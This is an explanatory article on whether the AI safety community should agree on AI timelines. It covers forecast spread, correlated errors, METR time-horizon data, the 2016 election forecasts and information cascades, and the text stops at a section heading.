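# Should the AI safety community agree on when advanced AI will arrive? Spread and shared error in AI timelines

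## What is an AI timeline, and what does it mean for a community's timelines to be spread out?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability or have a specified effect on the world. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, plan around such forecasts. Someone who expects advanced AI within two years has little reason to begin a five-year doctorate in AI safety, but may have a very good reason if they expect it in 2045. Many of these people also read one another's forecasts and revise their own at about the same time. This raises the question of whether a community does better when its members' timelines differ or when they settle on one.

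A timeline means little until the forecaster says which threshold AI is expected to reach. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI well beyond them, but nearly everyone defines these terms differently. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a threshold based on AI's effects. He uses the term transformative AI for the point at which AI changes civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could arrive years apart, so the term remains vague. Ord chooses it because plans that come to fruition after that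 point are likely to be disrupted, and planners mostly want to know the deadline.

### Why a single year conveys so little

Daniel Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for expecting advanced AI soon, publishes his forecasts as full probability distributions. Ord reproduces one of them, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. His 80% interval runs from 2027, by which he gives a 10% chance of arrival, to some time after 2050, by which he gives a 90% chance.

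Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan made only for the next term, the most likely one, would cover a case that Kokotajlo thinks has about a one in three chance.

The distribution is lopsided. Only three years separate its 10% year from its median, and more than twenty separate the median from the 90% year. With a shape like this the peak and the median are different years, and two people who hold exactly the same forecast can sound as if they disagree. One mentions 2028 as the most likely year and the other remarks that it probably won't happen before 2030. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the public argument over timelines is of this kind. He also doubts that listeners hear a named year as a median: told "four years", almost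 everyone will understand something like three to five. (The best-known named year of all, in the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), was its authors' most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later.)

Ord's distribution has a similar shape but is broader. His median is 2038 for AI that could seize control of the world if it were misaligned and that has doubled the pace of science and technology. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. The two medians are eight years apart, but 2038 is well inside Kokotajlo's interval and 2030 is just inside Ord's. Wide intervals were common before either man published these figures. Ord cites a 2023 summary of leading estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in which every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide.

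### Three senses of spread

When people call a community's timelines spread out, they may have any of three things in mind:

- **Width** is how broad one person's probability distribution is.
- **Disagreement** is how far different people's distributions lie from one another.
- **Variety of work** is how far the community's projects differ in the arrival date at which they would pay off.

A simple example shows the difference between wide forecasts and disagreement. Suppose that AI can arrive only in 2030 or 2040, and that a community has four researchers. In one version, all four give each date a 50% chance. In another, two are certain of 2030 and two are certain of 2040. The average of the four forecasts gives each date a 50% chance in both versions, but the spread in that average comes entirely from the width of individual forecasts in the first version and entirely from disagreement in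 the second.

A standard identity in statistics covers the general case:

*variance of the averaged forecast = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of the individual means*

The first term on the right measures width and the second measures disagreement. The sum is 25 + 0 (in squared years) when everyone says 50%, and 0 + 25 when everyone is certain. Either way the total is 25, a standard deviation of five years. Readers therefore can't tell from a chart of a community's average forecast, however broad, whether its members are each unsure or disagree with one another. Usually there is some of both. Ord compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, and observes that each is broad, that they overlap a good deal despite very different medians, and that the three together are broader than any one of them.

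Neither kind of spread in belief guarantees that people will do different work. Take the four researchers who all say 50%. Two of them might draft emergency rules for AI companies, which would be useful if AI comes in 2030, while the other two start a research field that needs ten years to mature. They could divide the work this way because their skills differ, or because a third and fourth person drafting rules would add little. Or all four might draft the rules. The researchers who are certain, and who disagree completely, could also end up doing the same kind of project if the only funder pays for just one kind. A community that wants to guard against a wrong date therefore needs projects suited to several dates, and it can have them even if everyone agrees on the forecast.

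### A person's own view and what others add to it

Forecasters also distinguish between what they would believe from the arguments alone and what they believe after taking other people's views into account. Suppose a researcher reads the arguments and arrives at a median of 2040. That is her *independent impression*, which some call an inside view. She then learns that several colleagues, who she thinks are as careful as she is, say 2030. She moves to 2034, and this is her *all-things-considered view*, the one she should bet on. If she had dropped her own estimate and adopted 2030 because she trusts her colleagues, that would have been *deference*.

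How spread out a community's timelines look depends on which kind of view is surveyed. If each of the four researchers who were certain of a date decides that the other three are as likely to be right as they are, and gives all four views equal weight, each will now say 50% for 2030 and 50% for 2040. The disagreement between them has become width in each person's timeline, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. An observer who surveys only all-things-considered views could easily conclude that no one in the community ever had a distinct opinion.

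Usage varies. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, also speaks of its "all-things-considered views", for instance in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* update of December 2025. It uses the term to distinguish its members' final views from the output of its quantitative model, on which those views only partly rest. A member's all-things-considered forecast in this sense might defer to outsiders a lot or hardly at all.

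### How far apart forecasts lay at the end of 2026

The earliest dates in wide circulation come from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone in Kokotajlo's distribution above, will arrive before 2028. The distribution that Ord reproduced is therefore out of date, because it gave a 27% chance by 2028 and the group now gives a higher chance to an earlier deadline.

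The change was abrupt. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The biggest reason for the November shift was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had examined the AI company Anthropic from the inside. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times. Their August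 model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much weight to give the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Any outsider who changed their timeline a lot because of the report was to some extent trusting METR. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, stopped short of the group's conclusion in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

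Other forecasters name later dates, mostly for different milestones. The essayist Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2034 in *My AI Opinions* (2026) for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Ord reports that Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

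Pooled forecasts also cover a wide range. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period. Ord describes the site's current estimate as very broad. He also cites surveys by Grace and colleagues, who asked thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The expected wait was about 30% shorter in the second survey, but the 80% intervals of the pooled answers still ran from years to centuries.

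| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI at least matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There’s No Time*) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
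| Patel (reported by Ord) | Reported in 2026 | AI that learns any white-collar job as readily as a person | Median 2032 |
| Alexander (*My AI Opinions*) | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord (Forethought) | 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil (reported by Ord) | Reported in 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

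Different definitions explain part of the gap between the rows, and Alexander's forecast gives an idea of how much. He separates the date when AI *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it actually *does* half of them, and gives even odds that the second comes less than ten years after the first. Medians don't strictly add, but his date for the second must fall somewhere in the 2040s. Changing the definition therefore moves his forecast by about a decade, which is nearly the whole gap between his 2034 and Erdil's 2045.

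The choice of milestone can even change which of two forecasters has the shorter timeline. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* used another milestone, the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the time of the update, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. One forecaster who commented on the update reported views close to Lifland's overall, but with a shorter timeline to the Automated Coder and a longer one to AI that matches top experts.

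Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Kokotajlo's distribution is for AI that matches the *top* experts, which sounds harder than automating ordinary remote work, yet his median was 2030 and Erdil's is 2045. METR's report can't account for this, since both figures are older than the report. Erdil's wording may require that AI is actually doing the work, which could explain some of the fifteen years. A change of definition can shift a date by as much as a decade. But Kokotajlo and Erdil also answered an identically worded question in 2023, about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were still far apart. (Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later since then, and Erdil's earlier.)

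People draw opposite conclusions from a gap of this size. Some think the disagreement protects the community, because if everyone shared a wrong forecast, everyone would have prepared for the wrong date. Forecasters who reason separately make different mistakes, so a few of them will probably have kept working on the possibility the rest neglected.

Others think the community should try to agree on a timeline, because a forecaster who ignores what equally well-informed colleagues believe is ignoring evidence, and a group that pools its knowledge should forecast better than most of its members. Agreement also makes it easier for people to act together, for instance by pressing governments for one policy on one schedule.

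## How much do many forecasts help if they share the same errors?

Averaging forecasts works because errors cancel. If one forecast is six years too early and another is six years too late, their average is right. If both are six years too late, so is their average, and adding a third with the same error won't help. How much to trust a community's average timeline therefore depends on how much its members' errors have in common.

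### What disagreement does to the error of an average

An exact formula connects the error of an average to the spread of the forecasts in it. Suppose each person names a single date. Let *x* be one person's date, *m* the average of all the dates and *T* the true date. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)*

Squaring both sides gives:

*(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²*

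Now average this over everyone in the group. The middle term vanishes, because people's distances above and below *m* add up to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is:

*(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)²*

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem and summarizes it by saying that crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Since variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

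This sounds like a strong argument for disagreement, but it is a weaker one than it seems. Suppose that AI arrives in 2031, and compare a scattered group of four forecasters with a close one:

| Group | Forecasts | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 2028, 2031, 2034, 2047 | 2035 | 68.5 | 52.5 | 16 |
| Close | 2034, 2035, 2035, 2036 | 2035 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 16 |

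Both averages are four years late. The scattered group has about a hundred times the variance, but its average is no more accurate, because its members' average squared error is higher by as much as its variance is. Three of its four members are closer to the truth than their average is. The group's average squared error is high mostly because of one very bad forecast, 2047.

The close group would mislead a planner much more than the scattered group, though. Someone who consulted the close group would probably prepare for 2035, give or take a year, and AI would arrive before the earliest date anyone in it had named. Because those forecasts agree, the planner would have little reason to suspect such a large error. The scattered group's dates include the right one, and nobody would mistake them for a precise estimate.

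Spread improves an average when it puts people on opposite sides of the truth. If a fifth member joins the close group and says 2035, the average doesn't move. If she says 2027, she is as wrong as the average was, but in the other direction, so the new average is 2033.4 and the error falls from 4 years to 2.4. If she says 2047, she adds even more spread, but the error grows to 6.4 years. To improve its forecast, a community needs people whose errors differ from those of its current members. More spread alone isn't enough, because nobody knows in advance which side of the average the truth is on.

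Critics say enthusiasts read too much into the theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), which examines Page's wider work on diversity, argues that a group's ability matters as well as its diversity and warns against drawing social lessons from mathematics too quickly. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the theorem is pure algebra. It would hold even if the estimates were replaced with measurements of fireflies' brightness, so it can't show that people ought to compromise.

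The essay also shows that the advantage of averaging depends on how one measures error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) gives the general condition that averaging beats picking a member at random whenever the measure of error is strictly convex, meaning that each extra year of error adds more to the penalty than the last. Suppose instead that the penalty is the square root of the error, so each extra year adds less. Two people forecast 2032 and 2040, and AI arrives in 2031. Their errors of 1 and 9 years give penalties of 1 and 3, or 2 on average. Their average forecast, 2036, is five years out and has a penalty of 2.24. Averaging therefore does worse than picking one of the two at random, which can happen under this measure when everyone errs in the same direction. The harm from a planner's errors may well follow this pattern, since a law that comes into force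 five years after AI has transformed the world is perhaps not much better than one that comes ten years after.

### How many independent forecasters is a community worth?

How quickly the benefit of extra forecasters runs out depends on the correlation between their errors. Take *n* forecasters whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and suppose that the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. To get the variance of the average's error, add up *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, then divide by *n*²:

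*variance of the average's error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n*

With *k* forecasters whose errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

*k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

As the group grows, *k* rises towards 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, *k* is 1.98, so the group helps about as much as two independent forecasters would.

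| Correlation of errors | 4 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | No limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.247 | 1.25 |

If a typical forecaster's error is eight years, the average of 100 independent forecasts is typically off by less than one year. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 5.7 years. Adding another hundred forecasters of the same kind raises *k*, the equivalent number of independent forecasts, from 1.98 to 1.99, while halving the correlation raises it to 3.9.

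The statisticians Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out the theory behind such figures in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They let the errors of different sources depend on one another, focusing on errors that jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to several quantities at once). They proved that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and they derived upper limits on the set's precision that they called "remarkably low". They also found that, with positive dependence, the value of one more source to a decision-maker can drop very quickly, and even an unlimited supply of sources may be worth considerably less than knowing the answer.

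Forecasters' errors can have a correlation as high as 0.5 even if nobody copies anyone else. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. In a simple case, 100 forecasters have all read the same study, and each also has one finding that nobody else has seen. The study and the findings are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, so each forecaster predicts the midpoint between the study's date and the date based on her own finding. Half the variance of each forecaster's error then comes from the study, so the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5.

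Reading the study helped each forecaster, halving the variance of their error. But averaging the 100 forecasts gives the study half the total weight, when it should get only 1/101. If the forecasters had pooled their evidence instead of their conclusions, their combined forecast would have been as accurate as the average of about fifty independent forecasts, each as accurate as one of theirs, instead of two.

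### Shared bias is worse than shared noise

The formula for *k* is generous in one respect, because it assumes that the forecasters' errors would average out to zero if they could repeat the exercise many times with fresh evidence. They may not. Everyone might, for example, overestimate what a certain test of AI shows about real work. Page's slides give a fuller version, for the expected squared error of an average:

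*expected squared error = bias² + variance/n + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance*

Here bias and variance are averages over the forecasters, and covariance is an average over pairs of them. Adding people shrinks only the variance term. With a large group, nearly all the remaining error comes from the bias and chance errors that forecasters share.

Nobody can tell those two apart after an event that happens only once. Elections happen often enough for statisticians to measure at least how much error polls share. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. It split each poll's error into a part shared by all the polls for that election and a part specific to that poll. The shared part averaged about two percentage points, regardless of direction.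 Published margins of error generally leave it out because they cover only chance variation in who was sampled.

### What the 2016 election forecasts assumed

In the 2016 American presidential election, forecasters misjudged this common part. The main forecasting models all used state polls, and according to Brookings' *What do the models say about who will win in November*, three of them took those polls from the same collection, HuffPost Pollster. Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* reports that every poll-based model's central forecast had Clinton winning the same states and 323 electoral votes, but Trump won with 306.

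The models differed widely in their confidence that Clinton would win. On election day, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave her a 71% chance. The New York Times (2016) gave her 85%, Votamatic about 88%, HuffPost's *HUFFPOLLSTER* (2016) 98.2%, and Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium about 99%. FiveThirtyEight later wrote that the most important reason for its caution was that it assumed polling errors are correlated, both between polls of the same state and between similar states.

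Wang's forecast depended heavily on his assumption about the polls' shared error. He calculated that Clinton led by 2.6 points, meaning that the race would be tied if every state poll overstated her margin by that much. He set the likely size of the shared error at less than one point. Two days before the vote, in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016), he conceded that 1.1 points would be more reasonable and would lower Clinton's chance to 95%. The last two rows below apply his formula to larger errors.

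| Assumed size of the shared polling error | Clinton's chance with a lead of 2.6 points |
|---|---|
| Below 1 point (Wang's choice) | 98–99% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 4 points | 72% |
| 5 points | 68% |

If Wang's model had assumed an error of four points, it would have given almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's answer. Before the election, he thought an error of five points against the front-runner had no precedent. The day after the election, he wrote in *Looking ahead* (Wang, 2016) that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five, and that this explained the gap between his 99% and the lower figures elsewhere.

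The state polls did err in the same direction. Clinton fell short of her polls by four points in Michigan, five in Pennsylvania and six in Wisconsin, and losing those three states cost her the election. Chance's *Epic Fail?* records that on election morning FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the three results had been independent, he would have had a 0.8% chance of winning all of them. FiveThirtyEight's model gave him a higher chance than that, because in its simulations a candidate who beat the polls in one Midwestern state tended to beat them in the others.

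More polls would not have helped much. Votamatic's model used nearly 1,400 of them. After the election, its author reran it without any polls from the two largest contributors, 29% of the total, and the result did not meaningfully change. The remaining pollsters had made the same mistake. One likely source was the unusually large number of voters who hadn't committed to either main candidate, about 12% in the final national polls compared with 3% in 2012. Pollsters can't find out how people will vote before they decide. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the year's extra bias to undecided voters.

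Agreement between different kinds of evidence also misled people. Gelman (2016), in *Election forecasting updating error*, describes how he and a colleague combined the polls with tallies of early voting. They knew either source could be flawed, but both pointed to Clinton, which gave them what he calls "a false feeling of near-certainty". They had treated the two sources' errors as unrelated.

Some commentators recommended averaging the forecasts themselves. Good Authority's *A comprehensive average of election forecasts points to a decisive Clinton victory* (2016) told readers on election day to trust an average of dozens of forecasts made by various methods, which had Clinton ahead by five points in the national vote. She won it by about two. The same article mentions that models based on the state of the economy, without using polls, predicted a lead of half a point. That was closer,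 though one election can't show that such models are better in general. Still, because these models didn't rely on polls, their forecast was a warning that the polls could be wrong, and anyone who looked only at the average would have missed it.

Trump's victory also doesn't prove that 71% was the right number. The better argument for FiveThirtyEight's caution is that it was based, before the vote, on how accurate polling averages had been in presidential elections since 1972. AI forecasters have no similar record because transformative AI has never arrived, so they can't calculate a correlation from past errors. They can instead look at where their forecasts come from.

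### What AI forecasts have in common

Several of the best-known AI timelines depend on one series of measurements, METR's time horizons. METR gives AI systems about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each would take a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can run unattended. One of the series' main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, which means they doubled about every three and a half months.

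METR's time-horizon series has risen so steadily that forecasters are tempted to extend it. METR did so in the 2025 paper that introduced the series, projecting that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. One of the two methods behind the timelines in *AI 2027* also extended the series, and the other started from RE-Bench, a set of METR research tasks that is now part of the series. The AI Futures Project's later model uses time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland both run this model, but with different settings. Their medians for that milestone were two years apart in the spring of 2026, but both depended on METR's numbers.

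On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in those numbers. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the time horizon comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to each system's success rate on tasks of increasing length. The fit had included a penalty on steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. The strongest systems succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only near the longest task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain the fit. A curve that is too flat there reaches 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the time horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent systems' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less.

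Such a correction changes an extrapolation of the series in two ways. It lowers the latest point, and it slows the trend because recent figures fall more than older ones. METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading system on its list at the time, was about 12 hours. As a simplified example of the size of the effect, suppose that the figure was 15 hours before the correction, after sixfold growth over nine months, and that the older measurements did not change.

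| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Latest time horizon | 15 hours | 12 hours |
| Growth over nine months | 6 times | 4.8 times |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 4.0 months |
| Wait for a time horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) | 25 months | 29 months |
| Wait for a time horizon of 100 working years | 48 months | 56 months |

A forecaster who thinks that a working year is enough for transformative AI moves her date back by about five months, and one who holds out for a hundred working years moves his by about eight. They still disagree by roughly two years, as they did before, and a survey of their opinions would show a healthy spread. But both were wrong in the same direction for the same reason, and averaging their dates would not have removed any of it. (The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated than this, since it allows AI to speed up its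 own development, so its dates would have moved by different amounts.)

Two people can rely on the same data and still have slightly different errors. The correction would have had a different effect on someone who used METR's 80% time horizons. The penalty had made those too short, especially for earlier systems, so correcting it raises the starting point, which brings the date closer, and slows the trend, which pushes it back.

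A few months is small compared with 80% intervals that span decades, and METR has larger doubts about the numbers. The choice of tasks often changes the measured time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, and errors in the estimated task lengths may have inflated it by a similar amount. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original set for having just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the progress of 2025 took place.

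With growth this fast, however, even if every time horizon in the series is off by a factor of two, the date shifts by only one doubling, or about four months. The larger danger is that forecasters all misjudge what a given time horizon means. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that people who already know a project would finish such tasks faster, and that AI systems do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the quality of the whole result. If, for these reasons, AI needs a time horizon a hundred times longer than forecasters think before it can take over AI research, reaching it would take between six and seven more doublings, and everyone who made this mistake would be more than two years too early.

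The series is now less useful for the strongest systems, since METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, but forecasters still depend on METR nearly as much as before. The AI Futures Project's large revision in November 2026 came mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which moved the whole group's forecasts in the same month. METR may be right about Anthropic, and forecasters are surely better informed by its work. But as with the study that 100 people had read, their agreement afterwards adds little evidence beyond METR's own assessment.

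### What a forecast from other evidence would add

A forecast is separate from METR's work if correcting METR's figures wouldn't change it. Some forecasts clearly meet this test. Cotra's best-known model, from 2020, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then estimated when someone could afford it. That model is older than METR's time-horizon series, so it can't contain the series' errors. A forecaster could also use economic data on how fast companies are handing over whole jobs to AI and whether output per worker is rising. Another could start from how long earlier technologies took to go from first demonstrations to general use. Surveys of AI researchers draw on a much larger group of people, but they have a poor record of their own.

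These forecasts would probably look odd next to the others. Their dates might be decades later, or their intervals far wider, and they would often stay the same in months when the others changed. They could easily be less accurate, since economic data arrive late and the brain is an uncertain guide to computers. But they can still be worth more than another forecast of the usual kind. Suppose ten people all extend METR's series, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Together they are worth 1.22 independent forecasters, and adding more people like them could raise this to at most 1.25. An eleventh person whose errors are just as large but uncorrelated with theirs could raise it to 2.22. If the variance of her error were twice theirs, she could still raise it to 1.72.

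She can do so only if people weight her forecast properly. In a plain average of eleven forecasts, hers gets one-eleventh of the weight, and the group is worth only 1.46 independent forecasts. To reach 2.22, the ten who share a source must count roughly as one person, with 55% of the weight between them, and she must have the other 45%. Hardly anyone who surveys opinion on AI timelines uses such weights, and doing so is risky because nobody knows the true correlations and an independent forecast can still be bad. No source of evidence is completely separate either. Time horizons have grown partly because companies keep buying more computing power, so a collapse in investment would undermine both the forecasts based on computing power and those based on METR's series.

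Her 45% weight also depends on her forecast staying independent. If she sees that ten well-informed people have settled on 2029 and moves most of the way towards them, her errors become much like theirs, and she should get about one-eleventh of the weight.

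## How do forecasters come to agree without new evidence?

A forecaster who sees ten well-informed colleagues settle on 2029 may be right to move her forecast towards theirs, since they may know something she doesn't. But some of the ten may have moved their forecasts for the same reason, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In the extreme case, it reflects only what the first two people to speak knew.

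### How a cascade starts

Two 1992 economics papers modelled this extreme case: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. The process is easiest to understand when there are only two options.

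Suppose researchers decide, one after another, whether to plan for early or late arrival of transformative AI. At first they think the two equally likely. Each gets one private piece of evidence, which points to the correct answer 70% of the time, independently of everyone else's. They can see what earlier researchers chose but not the evidence those researchers had, and anyone who is torn follows her own evidence.

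The first person has only her own evidence. Suppose it favours early arrival, so she chooses early. The second person can infer her evidence from her choice. If his own evidence also favours early arrival, he chooses early. If it favours late arrival, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and leave him torn, and he chooses late. His choice therefore reveals his evidence in both cases.

Now suppose both chose early and the third person's evidence favours late. Her evidence cancels one of their two pieces, which leaves early with a 70% chance of being right, so she chooses early. She would also have chosen early if her own evidence had favoured it, so nobody learns anything from her choice. The fourth person is then in the same position, with two informative choices and his own evidence, so he chooses early too, as does everyone after him.

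If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels and the third person starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one option leads by two. The chance that two people in a row both have correct evidence is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the chance that both have wrong evidence is 0.09, and in the remaining 0.42 of cases they cancel out and the next two people decide. The probability that the cascade, when it comes, is wrong is:

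*0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%*

The chance that a cascade has begun is 58% after two people and 99% after ten. Once it has begun, a thousand more people can join without making it more reliable. If five people voted without seeing one another's choices, their majority would be wrong about as often as a cascade, while the majority of a hundred and one such people would almost never be wrong. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, undecided people flip a coin, which hides some of the second person's evidence and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%.

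Everyone in the model behaves sensibly, but it would be a mistake to treat a larger crowd as stronger evidence. An observer who understood the process would be only 84% sure that the crowd was right, however large it was. A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on so little evidence. If someone publishes one equally strong piece of evidence for late arrival, the lead for early arrival falls from two pieces to one, and the next person whose own evidence favours late arrival will forecast late arrival.

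Forecasts fit this model imperfectly, because a stated year reveals more than a yes or no. If the first two people say 2030 and the third says 2033, everyone can see that her own evidence favoured a later date, even if she gave their forecasts most of the weight. Anyone who knew how much weight she gave them could work out her original estimate. Cascades are more likely in decisions such as whether to leave a doctorate or which of two projects to fund, where other people see the choice but not the doubts behind it. They could also occur among forecasters who round, because someone who privately thinks 2033 but says "around 2030, like everyone else" hides information that others could have used.

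### One report counted ten times

Double counting is probably a more common problem for timelines, and it doesn't require anyone to ignore their own evidence. Suppose a research group publishes a median of 2035 with a standard error of 10 years, meaning that its errors are typically about that large. Ten people find the report convincing and repeat its date. A reader who doesn't know where they got it treats them as ten independent sources. She divides 10 years by the square root of ten and concludes that their average has a standard error of about 3 years. It is still 10, because all ten people have the report's error. (In terms of the earlier formula for the effective number of forecasters, their errors have a correlation of 1, so they are worth one forecaster.)

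She also gives too little weight to her own forecast. Before hearing from them, she had estimated 2050, also with a standard error of 10 years. If her error and the report's are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, she should settle halfway between the two dates. Counting the report ten times leaves her own forecast with only one-eleventh of the weight.

| | Report counted once | Report counted ten times |
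|---|---|---|
| Her combined forecast | 2042.5 | 2036.4 |
| Standard error she calculates | 7.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Her 80% interval | 2033 to 2052 | 2032 to 2040 |
| Her chance of arrival after 2040 | 64% | 11% |

She might now drop a project that needs until 2040 to produce results, even though the evidence she has seen suggests that she would more likely than not have time for it. If she publishes her new date, the next reader will find eleven sources that nearly agree, which may also reassure the people who wrote the report.

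People often fail to correct for such overlap even when they could. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate a number from four messages, which were based on independent, imprecise estimates by four computers. The first message was the first computer's estimate, and each of the others was the average of that estimate and one other computer's. Participants knew this and could have recovered all four estimates with a little arithmetic, but many treated the messages more or less as if they were independent. Someone who simply averages the four messages gives the first computer's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of the correct 25%. Other participants corrected for the overlap, and people did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to it. Readers of AI timelines have a harder task, because usually nobody tells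 them which forecasts overlap.

### When forecasters have reasons to agree or to stand out

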